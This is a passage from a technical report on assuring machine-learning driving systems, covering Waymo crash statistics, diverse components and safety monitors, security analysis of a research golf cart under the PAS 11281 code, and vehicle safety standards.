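The same problem affects much larger simulations. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated total is about 36 times RAND's 275 million miles, but simulated miles can replace real ones only to the extent that simulated roads produce the same failures as real roads. The golf cart tests show that a simulator can miss a failure that an experiment with cardboard and rollers exposes.

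### Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo now runs a taxi service without human drivers in several American cities. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts Waymo's driverless total at more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reported 271.3 million by the end of June. At roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the company drives RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, so the distance is no longer an obstacle for an operator of this size.

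However, Waymo drove these miles after putting its taxis into service, and RAND mainly objected to relying on such a trial before release. Waymo compares its crash record with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its taxis drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
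| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

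The record is much less informative about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would have occurred over the same distance with human drivers, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's main tables also combine deaths with serious injuries. RAND's formula assumes an unchanged vehicle, while Waymo's total covers years of driving in a changing set of cities.

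The crash rates for human drivers are uncertain too. Waymo adjusts its injury benchmark, assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, but leaves its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments unadjusted. The benchmarks exclude freeways. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article, makes a similar comparison over 56.7 million miles. Waymo publishes crash report identifiers so that others can check its counts.

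The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Its researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

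The police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The researchers also had to make many judgements about the data. For example, they considered only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes reported by all the companies serious enough for a typical driver to report.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless vehicles.

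Adelard's 2019 judgement that developers could not simply "drive to safety" therefore needs qualifying. Driving has produced strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities they serve. But Waymo could not have gathered this evidence before the taxis entered service, and the evidence does not apply to a golf cart with different sensors and software. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its vehicles are ready for the road, and uses the crash record to confirm that decision afterwards.

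## Limiting reliance on machine learning: diverse components and safety monitors

Neither proof nor testing gave the golf cart's builders strong grounds for trusting its vision network. They could instead design the cart so that a mistake by the network does not, by itself, cause an accident. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation often do this by giving one task to several differently built components, which is called diversity, or by adding a safety monitor. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended both in 2020. A developer who does this can make weaker claims about the network but has to show how the components behave together.

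### Why different components fail together

Identical copies of a component share its faults. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were not diverse.

Suppose a vehicle has two different detectors, and each misses one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person only once in a million. In the sixth TIGARS note, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Peter Popov of City cited two studies of conventional software that found a much smaller gain. One was a NASA-funded experiment from 1986 on missile-detection programs, and the other was a 2008 analysis of a programming competition with many thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second program made failure 10 to 100 times less likely. With the same gain, the two detectors would both miss one person in every 10,000 to 100,000, which is 10 to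 100 times as often as independence predicts.

The reason is that some cases are difficult for every program. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explained in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if one program fails, the case is more likely to be difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to see, and each detector misses only a tenth of these people. Each detector still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if the detectors' misses within this group are unrelated, both detectors miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the group, or one pedestrian in 10,000 overall.

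More generally, if θ is the chance that a detector misses a particular pedestrian, the chance that two such detectors both miss a random pedestrian is

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence leaves out the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between pedestrians. In the example, the variance is 99 times the other term. Two teams can work entirely separately and still get this result.

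The 10- to 100-fold gain is also only an average. Littlewood and Rushby found ample evidence that diversity helps in general, but estimating the reliability of a particular pair remained very difficult. In their report for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues gave the example of two cameras whose software each finds 85% of vehicles. They suggested claiming that both miss a vehicle only 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), supported by test results showing that the failures are independent. If the cameras missed exactly the same vehicles, the figure would be 15%. A developer can avoid assuming independence by counting how often both cameras miss the same vehicle in a representative test. This is practical for a rate of 2%, but not for one in a million.

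Voting among sensors also helps less when they miss the same objects. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that if five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority of them will find 99.1%. But if half of each sensor's misses are objects that all five miss, the majority will find only about 95%. They thought rain would probably cause inconsistent errors, which comparing the sensors could reveal. An object absent from the training data is more dangerous because every sensor may miss it.

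A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between two components, so the vehicle needs another rule. The golf cart gave priority to the lidar's distance measurements and used the stereo camera as a check. This loses some of the benefit of diversity whenever the camera is right and the lidar is wrong. Stopping when either one reports an obstacle would catch more obstacles, but it would also add the camera's false alarms to the lidar's, and the cart already stopped too easily.

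### Ensembles of networks

Developers can make networks more diverse by varying their training data, structure or software tools, then combine them in an ensemble. The TIGARS team tried this with a Donkey car, a small radio-controlled car with an onboard computer. One network classified each picture as showing a straight or a corner, then passed it to a specialist network for that part of the track, which set the steering angle.

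In offline tests, the ensemble did significantly better than a single network, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. The design improves accuracy but provides no backup, because only one specialist steers at a time and a single network chooses which one.

The team also built an ensemble for detecting attacks on computer networks. Its first neural network gave each communication session a score from 0 (an attack) to 1 (clean), and passed sessions with middling scores to a second network trained on such difficult cases. The ensemble had significant benefits over a single network. However, if the first network wrongly gives a session a score near 0 or 1, the session never reaches the second.

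### When retraining removes a backup

Attack detection also showed how an update can damage a diverse system. The team trained a network on 40% of about a million sessions from a public collection, then added another 40% and retrained it. They tested both versions on 170,603 other sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. Bloomfield and colleagues called these regression faults, after software engineers' term for a repair that breaks something that used to work.

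About 1,700 errors remain at 99% accuracy, and nearly half of them are the 784 new ones. The problem looks smaller in their comparison, which noted that the 784 sessions were less than 0.5% of the test set. The other figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from rounded accuracies.

| | Correct after retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before retraining | 165,900 | 784 |
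| Wrong before retraining | 3,000 | 920 |

Correcting 3,000 errors while introducing 784 new ones improves a network that works alone, if all errors matter equally. But it may be a bad trade if the network has to cover another component's weaknesses. Suppose a lidar misses 8 of 1,000 people in a test because their black coats reflect little of its light. The camera network misses 23 people, but none of those 8, so the two together detect everyone. After retraining, the camera network misses only 10 people, but they include the 8 in black coats, so the vehicle now fails to detect those 8.

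The TIGARS team did not study whether this happens in vehicles, but found nothing to rule it out. They did find regression faults within ensembles, where retraining improved the average results. They concluded that an average is not enough to assess a diverse system, because the overlap between failures also matters.

The Dstl report is less strict about this. It says that developers should show by testing that a retrained network performs as well as the old one. The attack detector would have passed that test easily. A better test would be to list every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, then check whether the vehicle's other components still handle it.

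### The safety monitor argument

A safety monitor only has to recognise approaching danger and start a safe response. Bloomfield and colleagues outlined an argument for such monitors in the first TIGARS note and developed it in the Dstl report.

Engineers first have to find out whether a monitor is feasible. They need to describe a region of operation that is safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the network. They also need to detect that the vehicle is leaving this region while there is still time to recover. A campus shuttle that needs 4.7 m to stop will not stop in time if its monitor reacts only when a person is 4 m ahead. If the monitor reacts to anyone within 30 m, including people on the pavement, the shuttle may hardly move.

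Bloomfield and colleagues described three kinds of monitor:

- An environment monitor checks for conditions in which the network performs badly. For example, a light sensor can show that it is too dark to fly a drone.
- A health monitor looks for signs that the network is under strain, such as unusual internal activity or an unstable answer.
- A behaviour monitor checks inputs and outputs against limits, such as a maximum speed that falls in bad weather.

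Simple conditions such as darkness are easy to measure. It is harder to detect that a scene differs subtly from the training data, and one approach is to train the network to report its own confidence. For each example, the network gives a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The training program then scores not P itself but

cP + (1 − c)T

where T is the correct answer. If T is 1 and the network predicts 0.2 with full confidence, the program scores 0.2, which is far from correct. With a confidence of 0.25, it scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. The network therefore benefits from reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and a penalty for low confidence stops it from doing so every time. But c is not a probability. Engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever they change the network.

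A health monitor can instead alter the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer and count how often the answer stays the same. This requires no access to the network's internals but, like pointwise robustness, it cannot detect a consistent wrong answer, such as one the network always gives to an unfamiliar object. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advised using it only alongside other monitors.

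Behaviour monitors have a different weakness, in that they may not react to a plainly unreliable estimate if its values stay within the permitted range. For example, a network's distance estimate could jump between 20 m and 40 m without triggering the monitor.

When a monitor detects a problem, the vehicle can correct its course, slow down, stop temporarily or abandon the journey. If all its sensors fail, it should still be able to stop safely using its last data on the vehicles around it. None of these responses is safe everywhere. For example, it would be unsafe for the golf cart to stop in the middle of a junction.

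The safety case then needs claims that the sensor performs as specified, that the monitors detect departures from the safe region in time, and that the recovery action works. It also needs a side claim that these together make the system safe. Most of the difficulty is in supporting the side claim, because it has to rule out failures that affect the sensor and the monitor at once. Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of the monitors in their example because a monitor needs stronger assurance than the sensor it checks.

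### Monitors and changing controllers

A monitor seems to offer an easy way to handle software updates. If engineers know how often the driving software creates a hazard and what proportion of hazards the monitor deals with (its coverage), then

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

They could measure coverage once and, after each update, estimate only the new hazard rate.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli showed why this is unsafe. A monitor's coverage depends on which hazards the driving software creates, and training changes the mix. Suppose the software causes 100 hazards over some distance, 90 from obstacles ahead and 10 from the side, and the monitor prevents only the accidents ahead, so the vehicle has 10 accidents. Further training cuts the hazards ahead to 10 but raises those from the side to 12. Without the monitor,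 accidents would fall from 100 to 22, but with it they rise from 10 to 12, and coverage drops from 90% to 45%.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. They recorded trips without the monitor at several stages of the network's training, then replayed them with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the car with its monitor less safe, although the network alone drove more safely.

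The experiment refutes the assumption that this cannot happen, but it doesn't show how often it would happen in a real vehicle, because the simulated car was primitive and its network only partly trained. Developers therefore have to test the network and the monitor together after each update, which removes much of the expected saving.

### Why a very simple monitor is different

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

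Let p be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and q the chance that the simple system has any fault that could ever make it fail. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one has such a fault. With p and q known, the chance that both fail on a random demand is therefore at most

p × q

If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100, the limit is one in 100,000. A difficult demand makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the simple system had a fault from the start. The limit is cautious because it assumes that a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does.

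In practice, engineers know neither number exactly, and their doubts may be connected. For instance, if they have misunderstood the reactor, both systems may be worse than they think. Littlewood and Rushby showed how to allow for this by estimating three quantities instead of two, under assumptions they considered plausible. They ignored hardware failures for simplicity and analysed false alarms separately.

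This argument gives designers a strong reason to keep a monitor simple. A monitor with a neural network cannot credibly be called fault-free, so a developer who uses one again faces the problem of overlapping failures. Some monitors without neural networks would not qualify as fault-free either, including the golf cart's lidar monitor, which had already missed or misjudged an obstacle in the laboratory.

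### When the monitor needs machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI in general in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They contrast two views. On what they call the trustworthiness view, developers make AI components reliable through careful training, testing and internal safeguards, and claim assurance for the components themselves. On the dependability view, which they favour, engineers trust these components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that they can assure by conventional methods.

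Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong assurance requires a detailed understanding of how a component works as well as tests. Engineers still lack that understanding for most machine learning, though researchers have made some progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to concepts. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that supporters of the trustworthiness view often fail to assess realistically the possible harms and the confidence needed to exclude them, but they accept that many systems need some of both approaches.

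The dependability view works well when a monitor can check safety without interpreting a complicated scene. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave and turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of a lane shared with cars and pedestrians.

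On an ordinary road, a monitor needs the positions of other road users. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against the objects the vehicle has detected, but if the vision network misses a pedestrian, neither the planner nor the monitor can take that pedestrian into account. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that traditional monitors often assume that perception is reliable.

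One response is to train another model as the monitor. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it checks and predicts how risky that component's output is. Such a monitor may catch mistakes, but a dirty camera lens would affect both the monitor and the component, and the developer must also assure a second learned component.

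Separate sensors help only if the vehicle combines their results properly. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the system classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, depending on which sensor had priority and what it reported, but never worked out her path. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, but its method of combining their results lost much of the benefit of their diversity. Bloomfield and Rushby note that newer methods are better but nobody knows how to assure them.

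An emergency braking system without machine learning could serve as a backup that engineers can assure. It might not need to understand every cause of an accident, because at the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions and none against side collisions at intersections. Braking hard in response to false alarms is also dangerous.

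Adelard's solution is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. Engineers give the strongest assurance to the shutdown system, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer.

In a car, the main network might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A conventional backup would detect an obstacle at close range and brake hard. A middle layer with its own perception could treat any unidentified object as an obstacle and change lanes earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby compared several such designs, including these:

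| Design | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Networks perceive the road and choose actions, with no monitor | Not assured |
| A conventional monitor checks the actions but relies on the same perception | Not assured |
| The same monitor relies on a combined picture from diverse perception systems | Weakly assured |
| A conventional backup has its own perception without machine learning | Assured, but may intervene too often or too abruptly |
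| Diverse perception, an action monitor and a conventional backup work together | Assured, with fewer interventions by the backup |

In the last two designs, the assurance comes from the backup, so it covers only hazards that the backup can detect and prevent. That may be enough for a drone in a fixed block of airspace. But a car whose backup cannot prevent side collisions still relies on machine learning to avoid them, however many layers it has.

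Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several specialised backups to reduce this gap. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while on a highway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and control the car's speed. The car would need a reliable way to recognise which situation it is in. They think recognising the situation might be simple enough to do without machine learning, but they have not built such a system.

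How much a car needs these safeguards depends on the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible that the public will expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. By RAND's formula, showing with 95% confidence that a car has a hundredth of the human death rate would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or more than a century at Waymo's 2026 pace. At that target, strong assurance has to come from the design. If the public would accept a car only somewhat safer than a human driver, the safety argument could rely much more on the networks' own record.

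## Security: applying a code of practice to the golf cart

A backup system guards against faults that occur by chance, but an attacker can look for a situation that defeats the main system and then create it. In the Sizewell B example, the limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of both protection systems failing depends on the complex one failing on only one random demand in 1,000. If an attacker can produce a demand that always defeats the complex system, the limit rises to one in 100, the chance that the simple system has a fault, even if the attacker never touches the simple system.

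BSI's code of practice PAS 11281, *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), describes how attacks affect safety analysis in general. Attacks change how likely existing hazards are, and can make plausible the ones that engineers had dismissed as incredible, but they rarely create new kinds of hazard. They also undermine the assumption that components fail independently. Each extra component gives an attacker another target, so the safety gained from redundancy may shrink or almost disappear.

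A safety case that ignores attackers may therefore rest on false side claims, including the claims about diversity meant to make up for weak evidence about the vision network. Bloomfield and colleagues called such a case "incomplete and unconvincing". Their remedy, security-informed safety, counts deliberate attacks among the causes of harm. They also rejected the common argument that attackers cannot reach a safety system because it is isolated from the outside world, since supposedly isolated systems are often connected after all.

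### The code and its authors

BSI is the British Standards Institution, the national standards body. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI produces quickly for a sponsor, and it does not have the status of a British Standard. This one consists of recommendations for vehicles, roadside equipment, repair shops and digital services. It covers theft and privacy only where they affect safety. The recommendations come in six groups.

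| Group | Example of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Security policy, organisation and culture | Include evidence about security risks in every safety case |
| Security-aware development process | Assess the risks from hacking, deception of staff, substituted components and physical attack |
| Maintaining effective defences | Keep the system secure while it is in operation |
| Incident management | Decide within 24 hours whether a suspicious event is a security incident |
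| Secure and safe design | Divide computer networks into segments so that an attack cannot spread easily |
| Contributing to a safe and secure world | Tell other organisations about weaknesses that affect their products |

Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop, Eoin Butler and Robert Stroud of Adelard wrote the code. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which Adelard also names as a funder of TIGARS, sponsored it. Bloomfield, Bishop and colleagues (2018) explained in *Security-Informed Safety* that they used CAE to work down from a claim that security problems pose no unacceptable risk to safety. They then compared the result with British, European and American guidance, and wrote a sister code for railways in the same way.

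In the TIGARS note on security, written with Gareth Fletcher, Bloomfield and Bishop recommend their own work, PAS 11281. Adelard also invites companies to contact it for help with the code. The code's steering group included McLaren, Ricardo and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is some reassurance about its contents. But TIGARS did not try any other security code on the golf cart, so its results don't show that PAS 11281 is better than the alternatives.

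### A seven-step risk assessment

The TIGARS note sets out a process for assessing risk when attackers are among the causes:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the people with a stake in it.
2. Collect existing safety analyses, and decide which attackers and how much harm to consider.
3. Find and resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policy.
4. Go through the architecture looking for hazards, their causes and the protection already in place.
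5. Develop specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with severe consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability an attacker would need and the damage that could follow.
7. Review the defences and the remaining uncertainty, and add controls where necessary.

Conflicts like those in step 3 can be serious. BSI's example is an access system that stays locked when it fails, which keeps intruders out but traps people inside during a fire.

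TIGARS applied only step 4 to the golf cart, so the team could identify ways to cause harm but had no basis for ranking them. A developer with a limited budget needs to know which to deal with first. For example, an attacker can cover a camera lens with a piece of tape, but needs access and skill to alter messages inside the vehicle.

An attack's likelihood is also harder to estimate than a component's failure rate, because it can change overnight when somebody releases a new tool. BSI suggests rating attackers by capability instead. A well-organised criminal group, at level 4 of 5, can spend several weeks on an attack and use every publicly available tool. A hostile state, at level 5, can spend years and develop its own tools. Designers can aim to withstand attacks up to a chosen level and rely on recovery plans for anything beyond it. For the golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues assumed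 sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because an attacker can buy a vehicle and practise on it once it is on sale.

### The hazard study

A hazard and operability study, or Hazops, is a systematic way to find out what happens when part of a design departs from its intended behaviour. The team applies a set of guidewords, such as "no action", to each flow of data between components. For each departure, it records the possible causes, the hazard that could result and anything that reduces the risk.

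To cover security, engineers add malicious acts to the causes. The full method also has extra guidewords for security and brings security specialists into the team. On the golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues used the standard guidewords and concentrated on three connections that involved machine learning. They published this entry as an example:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Guideword | No action |
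| Departure | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure; tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | Unnecessary safety stops |
| Existing protection | Cross-check against the lidar; checks before each test |
| Recommendations | A diagnostic for loss of the camera feed; a diagnostic for image quality |

The two causes need different diagnostics. If the camera breaks, no pictures arrive, and a check on the feed will detect that. If somebody tapes over the lens, the camera keeps sending pictures, but they are all dark, so only the check on image quality can reveal the problem. A small obstruction at the edge of the lens might get past both checks.

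Neither diagnostic keeps the cart moving. When its cruise control fails, the cart makes an emergency stop, and the hazard is that this happens too often. The diagnostics could help an operator restart the cart sooner, but the person with the tape would still have stopped it. The cart might instead continue slowly on lidar alone, but the lidar had already proved unreliable in part of the camera's blind spot, and a covered lens extends that blind spot to the camera's entire view.

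Parts without machine learning are vulnerable too. If an attacker sent false data to the planner, which sets the target speed, the cart could drive into an obstacle that the lidar had correctly detected. This could happen even if engineers had proved the planner correct.

The attacker could also trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment. Suppose the cart spends 1% of its time crossing junctions. About one random false stop in 100 would leave it in a junction, but an attacker could stop it there every time. An estimate of the harm from false stops that assumes they happen at random would then be far too low.

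Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that attacks on the machine learning components were a credible threat if an attacker could change the components' inputs or outputs. They also identified further alarms and monitoring that the cart could use. They did not attack the cart, so the study shows what an attacker with access could do, but not how hard it would be to get that access.

### Adding security to a finished design

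Engineers often protect messages against accidental corruption with a checksum, a number calculated from the message. But an attacker who knows the formula can change an obstacle's distance from 4 m to 40 m and calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature is much harder to forge because it depends on a secret key.

The golf cart, like most cars, has an internal network called a CAN bus. Its messages carry only 8 bytes each, so signing every one is not feasible. BSI describes two other defences. One is to partition the network, so that a compromised entertainment system, for example, cannot send commands to the brakes. BSI considers this probably the best solution, but hard to add to an existing vehicle. The other is to monitor the network for unusual traffic, since an attacker generally has to send messages at a much higher rate to override the genuine ones. Monitoring is easier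 to add, but responding safely is difficult when the vehicle is travelling at speed.

PAS 11281 therefore lends some support to the 2019 warning that security added as a project goes along may not fit the design. It identifies the network layout as a decision that is hard to reverse. The golf cart shows how easily a project can get past that decision before dealing with security. Engineers need to know what is connected to a network before they can partition it, but the cart's documentation did not describe all of its connections, and the team had to work out some of the wiring by trial and error before it could run the laboratory tests.

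Bloomfield and colleagues compared the project with the code and found that the cart's developers had done only preliminary work on security. They also judged that the code would be challenging for industry as a whole. One research vehicle is weak evidence for that, and they acknowledged that a more mature system might have given different results. A better reason to expect difficulty is that many of the decisions depend on expert judgement, and they believed the industry needed more people trained in both safety and security.

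Adelard advised applying the code partially, to suit each stage of the innovation life cycle. This is sensible because a plan to recall vehicles from customers is of little use for a cart on rollers in a laboratory, and BSI allows developers to leave out disproportionate measures if they record why. But the team did not work out which clauses belong to which stage, and listed the feasibility of applying the code progressively as a subject for research.

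Developers could reasonably prioritize security measures by how hard each decision would be to change later. They should settle the network's layout, the separation of safety functions and a secure way to install updates in the first design they expect to keep, but diagnostics and incident plans can wait. A prototype that the developer will discard needs little of this, though many prototypes gradually become products.

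### What manufacturers must do now

When TIGARS ended, British car makers had guidance on security but no binding vehicle regulation. UN Regulation 155 has since made cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official approval that a vehicle design needs before sale. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne, manufacturers must run a certified system for managing cybersecurity and prove that they have protected each type of vehicle. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026.

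UNECE's consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes three supplements. The second, from 2024, improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Spoofing means passing off false data as genuine, as in the attack on the speed planner.

The regulation covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers with electronic controls and some automated quads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A golf cart that never leaves private land would probably be exempt. The agency also says the regulation's requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard that manufacturers widely use to comply.

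PAS 11281 remains voluntary. BSI released a new edition, *Connected automotive ecosystems*, in April 2026 to align it with other British guidance on self-driving vehicles. Under this edition, security staff broadly identify the threats and weaknesses, while safety staff assess the consequences and manage the risk. Each group can also alert the other to new problems.

The binding rules connect security to safety more loosely. Stroud's *PAS 11281*, a presentation by one of the code's authors, compares the code with ISO/SAE 21434, which covers threats to safety alongside financial, operational and privacy threats. The standard gives a general framework for managing these risks but no guidance on specific controls. A proposed UN document on interpreting Regulation 155 mentions PAS 11281 in three places, each time as something manufacturers "may" use. One of these passages suggests using claims,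 arguments and evidence to justify design decisions. So a manufacturer has to consider attacks that could injure people, but the recommendation to put the results into a safety case comes from the voluntary code.

Regulation 155 contains little that is specific to machine learning. A manufacturer can list an altered road sign or corrupted training data as a threat under the general process, but must find its own defence. In February 2026, the European Commission published a cyber risk assessment for connected and autonomous vehicles, and the law firm Osborne Clarke concluded that existing type approval leaves material gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the changes to Regulation 155 that a UN working group reported in September 2026 concern other matters, such as vehicles built in several stages and separate approval for components.

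The new edition of PAS 11281 takes a step towards covering attacks on perception: BSI now counts computer vision that reads road signs as a form of communication between the vehicle and the outside world. For outside data in general, the 2018 edition recommended checking that the data are authentic, unaltered and valid. These checks work poorly on a camera image. A signature can show that a picture came unchanged from the vehicle's own camera, but it cannot show whether someone has put a sticker on the sign. If the network then reads a limit of 30 as 80, the result is still a valid speed limit. The code also suggests confirming information with an independent source. The vehicle could check a speed limit against a map, but a map does not show where pedestrians are.

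## Standards and regulators: the 2019 survey and the rules since

In late 2019, the golf cart's builders had almost no long-established standards to cite for their vision network, whereas a car maker can justify its brakes partly by showing that they comply with such standards. In the eighth of the TIGARS notes by Bloomfield and colleagues, Makoto Takeyama, Shuji Kinoshita and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University surveyed the available documents and sorted them into three groups. Many of the most relevant documents were still unfinished.

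| Group | Available in 2019 | Still in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance and life cycles of systems in general | ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 on assurance; IEC 62853 on open systems dependability; three new standards on systems made up of other systems | Revisions of existing standards |
| AI in general | Principles from the OECD and the European Union's expert group; Google's advice to developers | Standards on AI governance and risk management; a report on testing AI-based systems |
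| Robots and autonomous systems | ISO/PAS 21448 on the limits of sensors and software; *Safety First for Automated Driving*, by eleven companies; Uber's safety guidelines | UL 4600 on safety cases; ISO 22737 on low-speed automated vehicles; an IEEE standard on fail-safe design |

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had set up their joint committee on AI only in October 2017, and it had published little except standards on big data. The OECD's principles, from May 2019, cover topics such as fairness, transparency and accountability, but they don't help an engineer decide how many people a pedestrian-detection network may miss.

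The Kanagawa group complained that standards committees duplicated each other's work. For example, one committee had a general risk management standard, another had a risk management standard for software and systems engineering, and the AI committee was planning its own. The group also wanted an authoritative introduction for newcomers, because IT companies were entering the market without the experience of traditional manufacturers and might neglect what they didn't already know. It wanted standards bodies to prioritize the hard problems of machine learning, such as testing, training data and systems that keep adapting, over documents that merely apply general rules to a new product.

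### What the main standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. For each malfunction that could hurt somebody, engineers rate how severe the injury could be (1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into a safety integrity level from A to D. Adding the ratings gives the same result, since a total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

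Suppose a fault could stop the golf cart from braking for pedestrians. Engineers might rate the severity at 2 because the cart is slow, the exposure at 4 because it is often near pedestrians, and the difficulty of avoiding harm at 3 because nobody is driving. The total is 9, so the braking function needs level C. Higher levels require more rigorous design, review and testing.

ISO 26262 also requires a safety case. In *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, MISRA (2024) notes that it published guidelines for the safety case's argument in September 2019. The car industry therefore faced a less stark choice between complying with standards and writing a safety case than the 2019 article suggested. In the first TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that most system-level standards and frameworks require some form of safety case, but objected that no standard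 could justify the machine learning components.

The laboratory tests show why ISO 26262 could not cover errors that occur without a malfunction. YOLO was doing what it had learned to do when it labelled the printed car "bed". No part had to be broken, so an analysis of malfunctions could easily miss the error.

The standard's methods for software also fit a network poorly. One of them measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, which is useful when a program follows different paths in different situations. But a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single photograph of an empty road can exercise most of the code without showing whether the network can detect a pedestrian.

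The Kanagawa group cited a partial remedy from Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who had studied how ISO 26262 applies to machine learning. The two proposed that engineers specify what they can, such as a pedestrian's plausible height or distance from the vehicle. This check could reject a detection of a pedestrian four metres tall, but it could not find a pedestrian the network had missed.

ISO 21448 was written for such cases, in which a system works as designed but causes harm because the design is not good enough for the situation. It also covers harm from foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and search for the unknown ones. The obstacle in the golf cart's blind spot was an unknown hazardous scenario until the lidar failed to detect it properly, which made it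 a known one.

It is difficult to know when to stop searching. Engineers set an acceptable level of risk and a target for testing, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The target may be a distance to drive without a certain kind of failure, which again requires calculating how much road testing is enough.

The 2019 version of ISO 21448 covered only systems up to Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. The full standard, published in 2022, also covers vehicles that drive themselves. But *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) concludes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

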